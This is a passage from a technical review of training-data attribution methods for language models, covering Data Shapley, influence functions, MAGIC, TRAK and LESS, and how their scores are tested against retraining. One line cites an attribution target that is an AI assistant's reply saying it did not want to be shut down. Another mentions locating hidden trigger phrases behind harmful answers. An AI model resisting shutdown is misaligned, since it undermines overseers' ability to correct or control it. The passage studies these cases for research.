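φ(z) ≈ ηₜ ∇ℓ(target, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ) − ½ηₜ² ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)ᵀ H Σ ∇ℓ(z′, θₜ)

Here H is the Hessian of the target loss, and the sum covers every example z′ in the batch. The new term measures how much the examples' effects overlap because of the target loss's curvature, and it splits each overlap equally between the two examples.

The one-weight model from the derivation of TracIn shows the difference. The target loss is ½(θ − 2)², the candidate loss is ½(θ − 3)², θ starts at 0 and ηₜ is 0.1. With two copies of the candidate in the batch, θ moves to 0.6 and the target loss falls by 1.02. The first-order approximation gives each copy 0.6, for a total of 1.2. The second-order term subtracts 0.09 from each, leaving 0.51 each, which adds up to exactly 1.02 because the target loss is quadratic. For GPT-2, the reported error for a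 single step is below 10 per cent with the first-order approximation and below 4 per cent with the second-order one.

The correction applies only to copies in the same batch. With batches of 128 and a pool of 270,679 texts, two given copies land in the same batch about once in 2,100 epochs. Otherwise they come up at different steps, and the earlier copy gets most of the credit, as with step effects. Unlike an ordinary Shapley value, the method does not average over orders. Its values describe what each example contributed to one particular run, whereas retraining on subsets measures what an example contributes on average to a type of training.

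Computing the values adds little work because training already performs most of the necessary calculations. A single backward pass through the batch and the target together produces everything needed to compute the dot products, without building a separate gradient for each example. In a test with GPT-2, training took almost the same time with first-order values as without them, and about twice as long with second-order values. Computing the individual gradients directly was more than 30 times slower than either.

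In exchange for this speed, In-Run Data Shapley requires one to choose the target before training starts. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) lists this as a key limitation. Scoring examples against a target chosen later requires saved checkpoints, as in TracInCP. The method also assumes SGD, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that it does not extend directly to Adam. An Adam update does not split exactly into one share per example. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* uses SGD as a stand-in for Adam.

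### Adding curvature

Influence functions put the inverse Hessian of the training loss between the two gradients:

∇ℓ(target, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(candidate, θ)

The correction gives less weight to directions in which the rest of the training data tightly constrain the model's parameters. It also lowers the scores of duplicates. If a dataset contains m copies of a text and no other text affects the same directions, the curvature there is m times as high as with one copy. At the same parameter values, each copy then gets 1/m of the score a single copy would get, whereas a plain dot product would give each copy the full score.

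For a model with 6.9 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it in full. Researchers usually compute the product of H⁻¹ and the target gradient once, then take its dot product with every candidate gradient. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain that older iterative methods often need thousands of steps for each product of H⁻¹ and a gradient, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Before their work, the largest model anyone had analysed with influence functions had 300 million weights.

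Grosse and colleagues computed influence scores for a model with 52 billion weights by using an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the layers as independent of one another and, within each layer, treats the inputs as independent of the slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs. Two small matrices can then describe a layer's curvature, one for the inputs and one for the slopes. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the full curvature matrix has 281 trillion entries, while the two small ones have about 34 million together. A further step corrects the estimated curvature along each direction. After fitting and decomposing the matrices once, one can reuse them for all targets.

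EK-FAC speeds up the curvature correction but not the candidate gradients, which take as much compute as they do in gradient similarity. Grosse and colleagues reduced this work by calculating each candidate's gradient once and comparing it with dozens of targets at the same time. They also limited the scores to the weights in the MLP layers.

TRAK combines gradients with the idea behind datamodels. It treats the trained model as linear in its weights, compresses the gradients by random projection and solves the resulting regression, which requires inverting only a small matrix of compressed gradients. According to *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), TRAK needs k(N + n) gradients for N training examples, n targets and k trained models or checkpoints. That is about as many as LESS needs with k checkpoints. But *Data Shapley in One Training Run* notes that TRAK generally has to average over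 several trained models to work well, and each adds a training run.

A reasonable case for dropping the Hessian is that influence functions assume training has reached a unique minimum of the loss. Language-model training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well. The Hessian can then have zero or negative curvature in some directions, which makes its inverse undefined or misleading. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add a damping constant λ to the curvature in every direction. They describe the result as answering a different question, which is how the model would change if one trained it a little more on the candidate while keeping its outputs and weights close to their current values.

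Damping can also remove most of the curvature correction. Suppose the curvature is 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another, and the target gradient is (1, 1). Candidate P has the gradient (1, 0) and candidate Q has (0, 0.5). Dividing by the curvature gives P a score of 0.1 and Q a score of 5, so Q ranks first. Adding a damping term λ = 100 to the curvature changes the scores to 0.0091 and 0.0050, so P ranks first, as it does with plain dot products. If λ is much larger than the curvature, the inverse is almost the same in every direction, so the ranking is that of the dot-product score.

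One experiment in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* is consistent with this argument. It used rewritten versions of a training text as targets and ranked about 320,000 training texts for each. For heavily paraphrased versions, the original text had an average rank of 32.3 with first-order values, 32.0 with second-order values and 39.3 with influence functions. For new texts that shared only the original's topic, the average ranks were 145.6, 141.6 and 292. But curvature was not the only difference between the methods, because the influence functions used only the final model while the other two scores used the whole run. The second-order values also correct for curvature differently from influence functions, using the curvature of the target loss within one step.

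### Following the effect to the end of training

Instead of assuming that training has converged, one can trace how later steps change the effect of an earlier one. This is called unrolling. For plain SGD, a step on the candidate at time t changes the final weights by approximately

−(I − η_T H_T) … (I − ηₜ₊₁ Hₜ₊₁) ηₜ ∇ℓ(candidate, θₜ)

where T is the last step, I is the identity matrix and each H is the Hessian of the batch loss at that step. If a single weight has moved by 0.3, one later step with a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the difference to 0.27, and ten such steps reduce it to about 0.10. Gradient similarity leaves out all these factors, so it counts the full 0.3.

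SOURCE, a method by Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), approximates the product of these factors by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each one. It therefore needs candidate gradients and a curvature estimate for every segment, whereas an ordinary influence function needs them only at the final weights.

MAGIC computes exactly how a tiny change in a training example's weight affects the target loss over the whole run. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the data order and all other randomness, train the model, and then go through the run backwards, starting from the gradient of the target loss at the model's final weights. At each step, they record how much the final target loss depends on each example's weight in the batch, then carry the gradient back to the previous step. The calculation includes Adam's moment estimates, so it does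 not have to assume SGD. They extrapolate from the effect of the tiny change to estimate the effect of removing an example.

A training run has too many steps to save the weights after each one, so MAGIC recomputes many of them with the REPLAY algorithm. For T training steps, REPLAY needs only about log T saved states, but on the order of T log T steps of computation. In practice, computing scores for one target takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced REPLAY and applied it to models with up to 2 billion weights, including to select fine-tuning data.

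For a single CIFAR-10 test image, MAGIC took 15 minutes on an A100, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC needs a new backward run for each test image, and the running time of TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows with the number of images. They therefore become faster than MAGIC at somewhere between 20 and 100 images. For 1,000 images, MAGIC would take more than ten days.

MAGIC can score training data against a whole target set with one backward run, because it works for any single number that depends on the final weights, including the average loss over the set. Separate scores for each subtask, which LESS computes, would take 9 backward runs for TydiQA and 57 for MMLU. Each backward run takes three to five times as much compute as training, so MMLU would take as much as 171 to 285 training runs. MAGIC also requires training on every candidate, whereas LESS can score the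 whole pool after a warm-up on 5 per cent of it.

The training process also has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in how the data is weighted must have predictable effects on the model. Many standard training setups are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point usually fixes this, but MAGIC then cannot measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

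Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the computation needed for large numbers of targets. Because differentiation is linear, a backward run that starts from a weighted sum of many target gradients returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. They choose a limited number of these combinations, add a forward calculation for each, and estimate each target's scores from the results. One version, MAGE, aims to recover the scores themselves. The other, SPELL, gives every target equal importance so that those with large scores do not dominate. For 500 targets and a 92-million-weight language model, SPELL used 50 backward runs instead of 500 but kept only 39 per cent of MAGIC's correlation with retraining.

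The amount of compute MAGIC needs can determine which model a study uses. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) investigated whether Wikipedia edits about animal welfare influence language models. It applied TrackStar, the gradient-similarity method of Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, to a model with 8 billion weights, but applied MAGIC to a model with 1 billion weights, fine-tuned on only 236 short documents. It also repeated the MAGIC calculation with five different data orders, because individual documents' scores depended on the order.

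### Methods without a backward pass

Gradient scores take less compute than retraining but more than simpler ways of ranking training texts. BM25, a standard search method, scores a text by the words it shares with the target, giving rare words more weight, and needs no language model. Text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a vector, need one forward pass per text through a model that can be very small. A forward pass through an encoder with 68 million weights, the size of Influcoder, takes a few hundred times less arithmetic than a forward and backward pass through a model with 7 billion. Neither method uses the weights of the model under study, so each gives the same ranking whatever that model has learned. Gradient scores are worth the extra compute only if they add something to these rankings.

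One can also avoid computing a gradient for each candidate by training the model briefly on the target and measuring how the loss on each candidate changes. This works because the dot product is symmetric, so to first order, a step on the candidate lowers the target loss by the same amount as a step on the target lowers the candidate loss. In the one-weight model above, both predicted reductions are 0.6, and the true reductions are 0.555 and 0.58.

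*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* builds on this idea. Its method starts from the trained model and takes ten steps that make the target output more likely and, separately, ten steps that make it less likely. It then ranks each training text by the difference between its losses under the two resulting models. The steps change important weights less than others. Estimating each weight's importance requires gradients from the training data, but the same estimate works for every target.

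Apart from this estimate, the reverse method needs two forward passes per text for each target. Computing a text's gradient at one checkpoint takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so four checkpoints take about as much as twelve. Using these stored gradients therefore takes less compute than the reverse method when there are more than six targets, because each new target needs only a quick lookup in the gradient datastore instead of two more passes over the whole dataset.

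A fast filter can also reduce the number of gradients to compute. Grosse and colleagues used TF-IDF, another measure of word overlap, to pick out promising training texts and computed gradients only for those. But this filter can discard influential texts that use different words. For one target, an AI assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down, the most influential texts for the 52-billion-weight model shared few words with the reply.

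## Testing the scores against retraining

An influence score predicts how a change to the training data would change the target loss. The direct test is to make that change and retrain. Researchers remove a candidate example, retrain the model with the same starting weights, batch order and settings, and record how much the target loss rises. After repeating this for a few dozen candidates, they rank the candidates by predicted effect and by measured effect. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is the score's fidelity. It is 1 if the orders match, close to 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

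Suppose a score ranks four candidates A, B, C, D, and retraining ranks them B, A, C, D. The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of candidates and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. A and B are each off by one place, so Σd² = 2 and the fidelity is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Deleting an example from the dataset before retraining usually reshuffles the batches, so the retrained model also differs for reasons unrelated to that example. Leaving the example in its batch and setting its loss to zero is safer.

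### Noise in single-example effects

The random seed, which sets the starting weights and the data order, often matters more than any single training example. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this on all 60,000 MNIST training images, using 50 versions of the model (ten seeds with five checkpoints each) and 1,000 pairs of a training image and a test image. The true leave-one-out effects had an average p-value of 0.761, above the usual 0.05 threshold for distinguishing an effect from zero. The estimates were also unstable, with average p-values of 0.475 for gradient dot products and 0.247 for cosines. *f-INE* (2025) also reports that influence scores are inconsistent across seeds.

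*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common remedy, averaging the leave-one-out effect over several retrainings with different seeds. A test with one fixed seed measures the example's effect in a particular run, which suits someone explaining an existing model. Averaging over seeds instead measures the example's usual effect, which matters more for choosing the data for a future run.

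### Removing random subsets

Removing many examples at once makes the effect larger. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples whose effects are independent, have a typical size s and add up. The total effect of a random half then varies by about s × √10,000 / 2 = 50s. The training noise stays roughly the same, so the ratio of effect to noise is about 50 times higher than when removing a single example.

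The standard test of this kind is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, often halves, and add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset to predict how well a model trained on it will do on the target. They then train several models on each subset, average their target losses, and compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the average losses across subsets. Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, used 100 random halves and trained five small GPT-2 models on each, 500 in total. They compared versions of the method, all with a curvature correction, and the highest LDS was 0.39.

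Part of the gap between such figures and 1 is noise in the retraining results. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, divide the variance between seeds by the variance between subsets to get a noise-to-signal ratio λ. With R seeds per subset, noise divides the measured correlation by √(1 + λ/R). Even a perfect score could therefore reach only the following values on average (for the ordinary Pearson correlation, which is close to Spearman here):

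| Model and data | λ | Ceiling with one seed | Ceiling with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, QNLI (matching questions and answers) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 (encyclopedia text) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Vary and colleagues correct for the noise rather than training more models to average it out. Suppose results from models trained on the same subset have a variance of 0.4, and the two-model averages have a variance of 1.2 across subsets. Averaging two models halves the noise variance to 0.2, which leaves 1.0 for real differences between subsets. An observed correlation of 0.50 then becomes 0.50 × √(1.2/1.0) = 0.55. For GPT-2, using this correction to estimate the usual five-seed result from two seeds took 2.3 to 3.3 times fewer training runs for the same accuracy.

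Using few subsets also biases the Spearman correlation towards zero. If the true value is 0.40, the average result with four subsets is about 0.32. Vary and colleagues remove this bias with a formula that combines the Spearman correlation with Kendall's, which counts how many pairs are in the same order. With this correction, 32 subsets were as accurate on CIFAR-10 as 96 without it, and four gave a typical error of only 3.2 per cent. That error is for an average over many targets, however. For a single target and a weak correlation, 32 subsets still leave a standard error of about 0.18.

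The LDS depends on the scores of the whole dataset, but most users act on the highest-ranked examples. Scores can predict the results of retraining on random halves of the data well and still put the wrong examples in the top 1 per cent.

### Testing with only the final model

Someone who downloads a model usually has neither its training checkpoints nor the means to retrain it. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that such a person can measure how sensitive the finished model is to a training example, but not how much the example contributed to it. Their test continues training from the final weights, once with the example and once without, and compares the target losses. Since the model may still be improving, they subtract the change that further training causes anyway, and they average over 100 orderings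 of the data.

If further training is short, the single-step derivation of the score also applies, so leaving out an example changes the target loss in proportion to the dot product.

Wei and colleagues ran the test on four tabular datasets, on CIFAR-10 images, and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences for sentiment classification. The dot-product score matched the results best after a little further training and became less accurate as that training continued. It usually did better than the cosine, as the derivation implies. The accuracy of influence functions was steadier but never reached the dot product's best values. All methods did much worse on images and text than on tables. For SST-2, nearly all of the 50 examples tested had effects close to zero, with one or two exceptions in each direction.

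On the two tabular regression datasets, Wei and colleagues also compared the scores with leave-one-out retraining from scratch and found almost no correlation. Noise in the single-example effects may explain some of this. But gradients at the final weights estimate the effect of the next few training steps, and there is little reason to expect them to predict the result of retraining from random weights. Passing a further-training test is therefore weak evidence that the scores predict the effect of deleting data and retraining.

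Further training also takes a lot of compute. On SST-2, it took about 1,000 GPU-hours for 50 examples and 100 data orders. Wei and colleagues found that 10 or 20 orders gave most of the benefit, and they suggest using LoRA to reduce the compute further.

A test that needs much less compute than retraining takes a single training step on the highest-ranked examples and measures how much more likely the target becomes. Chang and colleagues did this for facts. Li and colleagues put the top examples into one batch, so each target needs only one step. On GPT-2, methods with a higher LDS also did better in this test, except for similarity between the model's hidden states (its internal vectors for a text). Li and colleagues therefore recommend the one-step test for models too large to retrain. But it favours gradient methods, because it measures the effect of a gradient step, which is what those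 methods estimate.

### Fidelity on GPT-2 and Llama

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured fidelity on small image classifiers and two language models. They left an example out of one training step, kept the rest of the run unchanged, and recorded the target loss at the end. This measures a narrower effect than removing the example from the dataset would, because an example that appears in three epochs still contributes to the other two.

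Deng and colleagues compared two methods that follow an example's effect through all later training steps. One assumes SGD, and the other follows AdamW, including its moment estimates. Both use the Hessian at each later step, which gradient similarity omits, so the results do not show how closely plain dot products or cosines match retraining. They tested TracIn only as a way of selecting data.

The errors fall into three groups by cause. A configuration error arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one used, such as SGD instead of AdamW. An algorithm error comes from an approximation, mainly the first-order Taylor expansion. A system error comes from rounding or from GPU operations whose results vary slightly. System errors also affect retraining, and they were small.

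| Model and training data | Learning rate | Fidelity assuming SGD | Fidelity following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 512 WikiText-2 passages of 128 tokens | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| The same | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 1,024 passages of 256 tokens | 0.00001 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| The same | 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 Alpaca instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| The same | 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
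| The same | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

If scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, a fidelity of 0.84 means that the score ranks about 82 per cent of random pairs of examples correctly. A fidelity of 0.48 corresponds to about 67 per cent and 0.16 to about 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Matching the attribution method to the optimizer used in training roughly doubled its fidelity for both language models. AdamW-based attribution is not always better, though. When Deng and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD version had a fidelity of 0.71 and the AdamW version 0.05.

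The rest of the error comes mainly from the straight-line approximation, which gets worse with a higher learning rate and more remaining steps. In the MNIST networks, the AdamW version ranked the examples within each batch almost perfectly for batches near the end of training, even at the highest of three learning rates. For GPT-2, the length of the run also seems to matter. With 256-token passages and a learning rate of 0.0001, increasing the number of passages from 512 to 1,024 lengthened the run from 48 to 96 steps, and fidelity fell from 0.67 to 0.33.

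Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error in each example's predicted weight change without retraining. In the MNIST networks, the estimated and actual errors had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89. The estimate could help identify less reliable scores, but no one has tested it on a language model yet.

Compression may have lowered the fidelity for the language models. Deng and colleagues could not combine random projection with AdamW, so they instead averaged the scores from ten small random selections of the weights. They acknowledge that a single small selection loses information and adds variance.

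These results still suggest that a simpler score should work when the learning rate is low and few steps remain, because later training then hardly alters an example's effect and leaving out the Hessian adds little error. The omission matters more over a longer run. The LESS score corrects the optimizer mismatch only for the step itself.

### Training on different parts of the ranking

*LESSER* (2026) tests LESS more directly by sorting the candidates into bins by their similarity to the target, training one model on each bin and comparing the target losses. For LESS, the rank correlation between a bin's position and its loss averaged 0.887 over several models and tasks. A version that uses only gradients from the output layer averaged 0.714, and RDS+, which compares hidden states, averaged 0.058.

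These figures can't be compared with the fidelities above because the errors of individual scores partly cancel within a bin. A score can sort large groups correctly while ordering the examples inside each group almost at random. But the test matches how people select data with LESS, since they train on a whole group of high-scoring texts. It also adds data instead of removing it, which matches the assumption behind the score.

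### Near-perfect agreement on 236 documents

MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, can predict the results of retraining accurately when its assumptions hold. In June 2026, Brazilek and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.2-1B, which they fine-tuned for one epoch on 118 Wikipedia passages about animal welfare and 118 other passages. They did ten runs, using five data orders for each of two sets of questions. For each run, they retrained the model five times, leaving out a different subset of the documents each time, and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. The Spearman correlation was 1.00 in all ten runs.

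Five subsets have only 120 possible orders, so a single perfect match would occur by chance with probability 1 in 120, far above the reported p-value of less than 10⁻²³. Ten perfect matches in a row are still strong evidence that MAGIC predicted these runs well, though the runs were short and used little data.

A passage about a restaurant group's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens was among the ten most influential in four of the five data orders, and several other passages made the top ten in three. If the true effects depend on the data order, a method can predict each run almost perfectly and still give different answers for different runs.

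The study's gradient-similarity scores, from TrackStar, came from a different model and different documents:

| | TrackStar | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2-1B |
| Documents | 72 | 236 |
| Comparison passages | From the same articles | Random Wikipedia text |
| Animal-welfare passages in the top 10, for questions on animal welfare | 67% | 100% |
| The same, for other questions about the same organisations and people | 49% | 40–60% |

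Half of the documents in each test were about animal welfare, so chance would give 50 per cent. Both methods linked these passages to the right questions. MAGIC's result looks stronger, but its task was easier, because a passage from the same article shares names and subject matter with the animal-welfare text. So the study does not show how far gradient similarity falls short of MAGIC.

### Early failures on large language models

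Doubts about these methods predate the recent fidelity tests. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions and plain gradient dot products on fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They decided in advance which examples ought to be influential and checked whether each method ranked them first. They did not measure the effect of removing single examples.

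One experiment mixed 20 harmful examples with varying numbers of harmless ones. The table shows how often each method ranked a harmful training example first, as a percentage of Llama-2-7B's harmful outputs. DataInf is an influence function designed for LoRA.

| Harmful and harmless examples | Chance | Dot product | DataInf | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 50 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
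| 20 and 60 | 25 | 29.2 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 and 230 | 8 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 97.7 |

With 230 harmless examples, the dot product did far worse than chance, so it must have systematically scored some of them too high. In one case, it matched instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression. Gradient length is a possible cause, but the study did not test cosine similarity, which ignores length.

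The gradient methods also had trouble matching sentences to training examples with the same grammatical task, and finding the hidden trigger phrase behind a harmful answer when the data contained several triggers. They did well on simple arithmetic, where the dot product found the right type of problem 98 per cent of the time for Llama-2-7B. Similarity between hidden states did better than the gradient methods in nearly every test.

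Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest several reasons. The inverse Hessian is hard to approximate, and damping can cancel most of its effect. Fine-tuning may also stop before the model has converged, or continue until the gradients have no consistent direction.

Their more fundamental objection is that a model's weights can change without a matching change in its behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on harmless data moved its weights by a distance of 0.13 and changed the rate of harmful answers by 0.24 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved the weights just as far but changed the rate by 90.7 points. This shows that the distance doesn't indicate how much behaviour changes, but influence scores also use the direction of the weight change.

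Matching a harmful answer to a harmful example is also only a proxy for influence. A twentieth harmful example may add little to the first nineteen, and He et al. found that ordinary instructions can weaken safety training too. The results show that raw dot products are unreliable for finding a known kind of example in a mixed dataset, but the tests didn't measure fidelity.

### Agreement between methods

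Comparing scores with one another needs no retraining. Schoenegger and Roth (November 2026) compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*. Four used gradients: raw dot products, gradients of unit length, Adam-adjusted gradients as in LESS, and an influence function. The other eight used hidden states, separate text-embedding models or word overlap. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on five tasks, then compared the methods' scores for 1,000 training documents in each of the 35 model-task combinations.

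They measured agreement between methods by the rank correlation of their full lists of scores, and by how well one method's scores predicted which of two random documents another would rank higher. The gradient methods often predicted one another's pairwise rankings well, but their rank correlations were much weaker. Pairwise accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only between some methods of the same kind. For Adam-adjusted gradients and the influence function, it was just 56 per cent on general instruction data. Gradient and embedding methods had almost no rank correlation.

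A full ranking consists of pairwise choices, so agreement on pairs of documents should be closely related to agreement on the full ranking. Schoenegger and Roth nevertheless conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking. The likely explanation is that their pairwise test fits a separate prediction rule for each target, and this rule can reverse the other method's order. An accuracy of 75 per cent then means a Kendall correlation of about +0.5 or −0.5 for that target. If the average correlation across targets is much closer to zero, positive and negative values must have cancelled out. A score that sometimes needs reversing is a poor substitute for another score, because users would have to know in advance when to reverse it.

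Agreement between methods also doesn't show that they are accurate. Schoenegger and Roth note that their study does not assess the quality of any method. Two gradient scores can agree because they share a mistake, such as ignoring how later training steps respond. Fairly accurate methods can also disagree. If two methods each have a Pearson correlation of 0.6 with the true effects, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1, because each may capture a different part of those effects. Agreement becomes useful evidence when one of the methods has already passed a retraining test. A score that needs less compute and closely reproduces that method's ranking on the same model and data is then probably good enough.

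### A test on a small budget

A practical test can use LoRA and a sample of a few thousand candidates, with the same learning rate and number of epochs as the planned run. The scoring models should have different seeds from the test models so that the two sets do not share random errors.

1. Train three models on the same data with different seeds and compare their target losses. This shows how large an effect has to be before the test can detect it.
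2. Sort the candidates by score into five bins of equal size, with similar numbers of completion tokens if possible. Train one model on each bin and one on a random sample. The target loss should rise from the top bin to the bottom, and the top bin should beat the random sample. For choosing training data, these six short runs may be enough.
3. If the scores will guide removal, draw 16 random halves of the sample and train two models on each. These 32 runs take about as much compute as 16 runs on the full sample. Compute the LDS with the corrections for seed noise and for the small number of subsets. With one target, this can separate a strong score from a useless one, but it can't separate 0.3 from 0.4.
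4. Repeat the calculation with BM25, text embeddings and completion length in place of the influence score. This requires no more training, because the same models can test any score. If one of these does as well, the gradients are not worth their cost.
5. Try the planned action on the sample. Remove or select the top group, do the same with a random group of equal size, and compare the results over at least three seeds. Measure the behaviour of interest as well as the target loss.

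## What a high score responds to: answer format, wording and content

A retraining test can show that training on high-scoring texts lowers the target loss, but it doesn't show what those texts have in common with the target. They may require the same skill or cover the same subject, or their answers may just have the same format, such as a single letter. A score that mostly reflects format will miss texts that teach the right skill in a different format.

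Xia and colleagues write that LESS "goes beyond surface form cues to identify data that exemplifies the necessary reasoning skills". Their main example is a TydiQA question that asks when Bengal was divided, based on a Bengali passage. BM25 ranked a Bengali fill-in-the-blank exercise first, and similarity between hidden states favoured a task about classifying hateful posts in Bengali. The top text for LESS was an English question about the year a quantum computer was shown to be possible, with a passage containing the answer. It shares the TydiQA task of answering a question from a passage, but is in another language and on another subject. In the benchmarks, BM25 selection was at best slightly better than random selection, and hidden-state selection was worse, so shared words alone don't explain the gains from LESS.

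But both answers are years, so the English text matches the target's answer format as well as its task. The MMLU example is just as ambiguous, because the target is a place-value question with the answer A and the top LESS text is a ratio problem with the answer a. Xia and colleagues also explain some selections by format, finding it natural that LESS drew mainly on FLAN V2 for MMLU because MMLU consists mostly of multiple-choice questions.

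Kim and colleagues cite several earlier results suggesting that high scores reflect surface form. In an experiment on one dataset, researchers shuffled the labels and found that early fine-tuning gradients followed the answer format. When He and colleagues searched harmless data for texts whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones, they found lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

### The same questions in seven answer formats

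Task and format usually go together in benchmarks. Tests of factual knowledge, for instance, tend to be multiple choice. In September 2026 Kim and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the same questions in different formats. They used five benchmarks:

- TriviaQA (general knowledge)
- SQuAD (questions on a passage)
- GSM8K (school mathematics)
- ARC-Challenge (science)
- CRUXEval (predicting the output of code)

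Each benchmark appears in seven answer formats, making 35 datasets in total. The formats fall into three classes. Two ask for a judgement (True/False or Yes/No), four ask for one of four labelled options (A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d), and one asks for the answer as a JSON record, such as {"answer": "Paris"}.

The gradient of the loss on the answer tokens was computed for 64 examples from each dataset. It excluded the weights that represent individual tokens, so that two answers could not look similar just because both contained the letter B. The score for each pair of datasets was the average cosine between gradients over all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of examples.

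These averages are not directly comparable, because the gradients in some datasets are noisier than in others. Kim and colleagues correct for this by treating each gradient, scaled to length one, as a mixture of a direction μ common to its dataset and random noise η:

g = √c μ + √(1 − c) η

If the noise is independent, the average cosine between two different examples from the same dataset is c. Between datasets A and B, it is √(c_A c_B) times the cosine of μ_A and μ_B. The adjusted cosine is therefore

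adjusted cosine = average cosine between A and B / √(c_A c_B)

Suppose the average cosine is 0.25 within dataset A, 0.16 within dataset B and 0.08 between A and B. The adjusted cosine is 0.08 / √(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.4.

Datasets with the same format but different tasks had an adjusted cosine of about 0.4. For datasets with the same questions but different format classes, it was close to 0. The 280 pairs that shared neither task nor format class averaged −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.008. So when two datasets' answers had different structures, having the same questions made almost no difference to their gradient similarity.

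The pattern held for eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It also held at ten points in OLMo's pre-training (from 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens), after each stage of OLMo's post-training, and at ten Pythia checkpoints.

Content still matters within a format. A dataset's adjusted cosine with itself is 1 by construction, and changing the task while keeping the format lowers it to about 0.4. The adjusted values describe the average direction of a whole dataset, whereas LESS ranks candidates by cosines that still include the noise, which are smaller, like the 0.08 in the example.

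None of the seven formats includes written-out reasoning. In most of them the loss covers only a letter, a digit or a word, so the subject or method can have little effect on the gradient. A worked solution contains the reasoning steps, so format may matter less in pools of long answers.

### Answer formats in the LESS selections

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the effect appears in real selections. Xia and colleagues had released the texts that LESS selected for each of its three benchmarks, for three random seeds. Kim and colleagues used simple rules to label these texts by answer format. The resulting labels matched those assigned by hand for 27 of 30 examples.

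| Target | Its answer format | Share of pool | Selected at | Share of selection | Portion of such texts selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Single letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times pool share | 3% | 18.5% |
| BBH | Written-out reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% | 12% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% | 9.5% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others, because LESS selected 5 per cent of the pool. Each selection contains more of the target's own format than chance would give, but format is far from determining the ranking. If LESS had ranked every letter answer at the top for MMLU, the ratio would be 20, but it is 3.7, and LESS left out more than four-fifths of the letter answers. Long answers make up 68 per cent of the pool, but their share of the MMLU selection is only a fifth of that, so part of the effect is a general preference for short answers.

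The BBH ratio depends on the sorting rules, which missed many rationales that lacked typical reasoning phrases. Counting every text from the pool's chain-of-thought source as written-out reasoning lowers it from 2.4 to 1.7.

These ratios can't distinguish a score that tracks format from one that tracks reasoning skill. BBH questions require reasoning, so either score would favour texts with written-out reasoning. The experiment with rewritten questions is better evidence on this point.

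Kim and colleagues point out that training on texts in the right format often does raise benchmark scores. They don't dispute the measured gains, only what a high LESS score means. A format match is useful if the goal is only a better MMLU result, but a high score is not enough to show which texts taught a model to reason.

### Rewording the target

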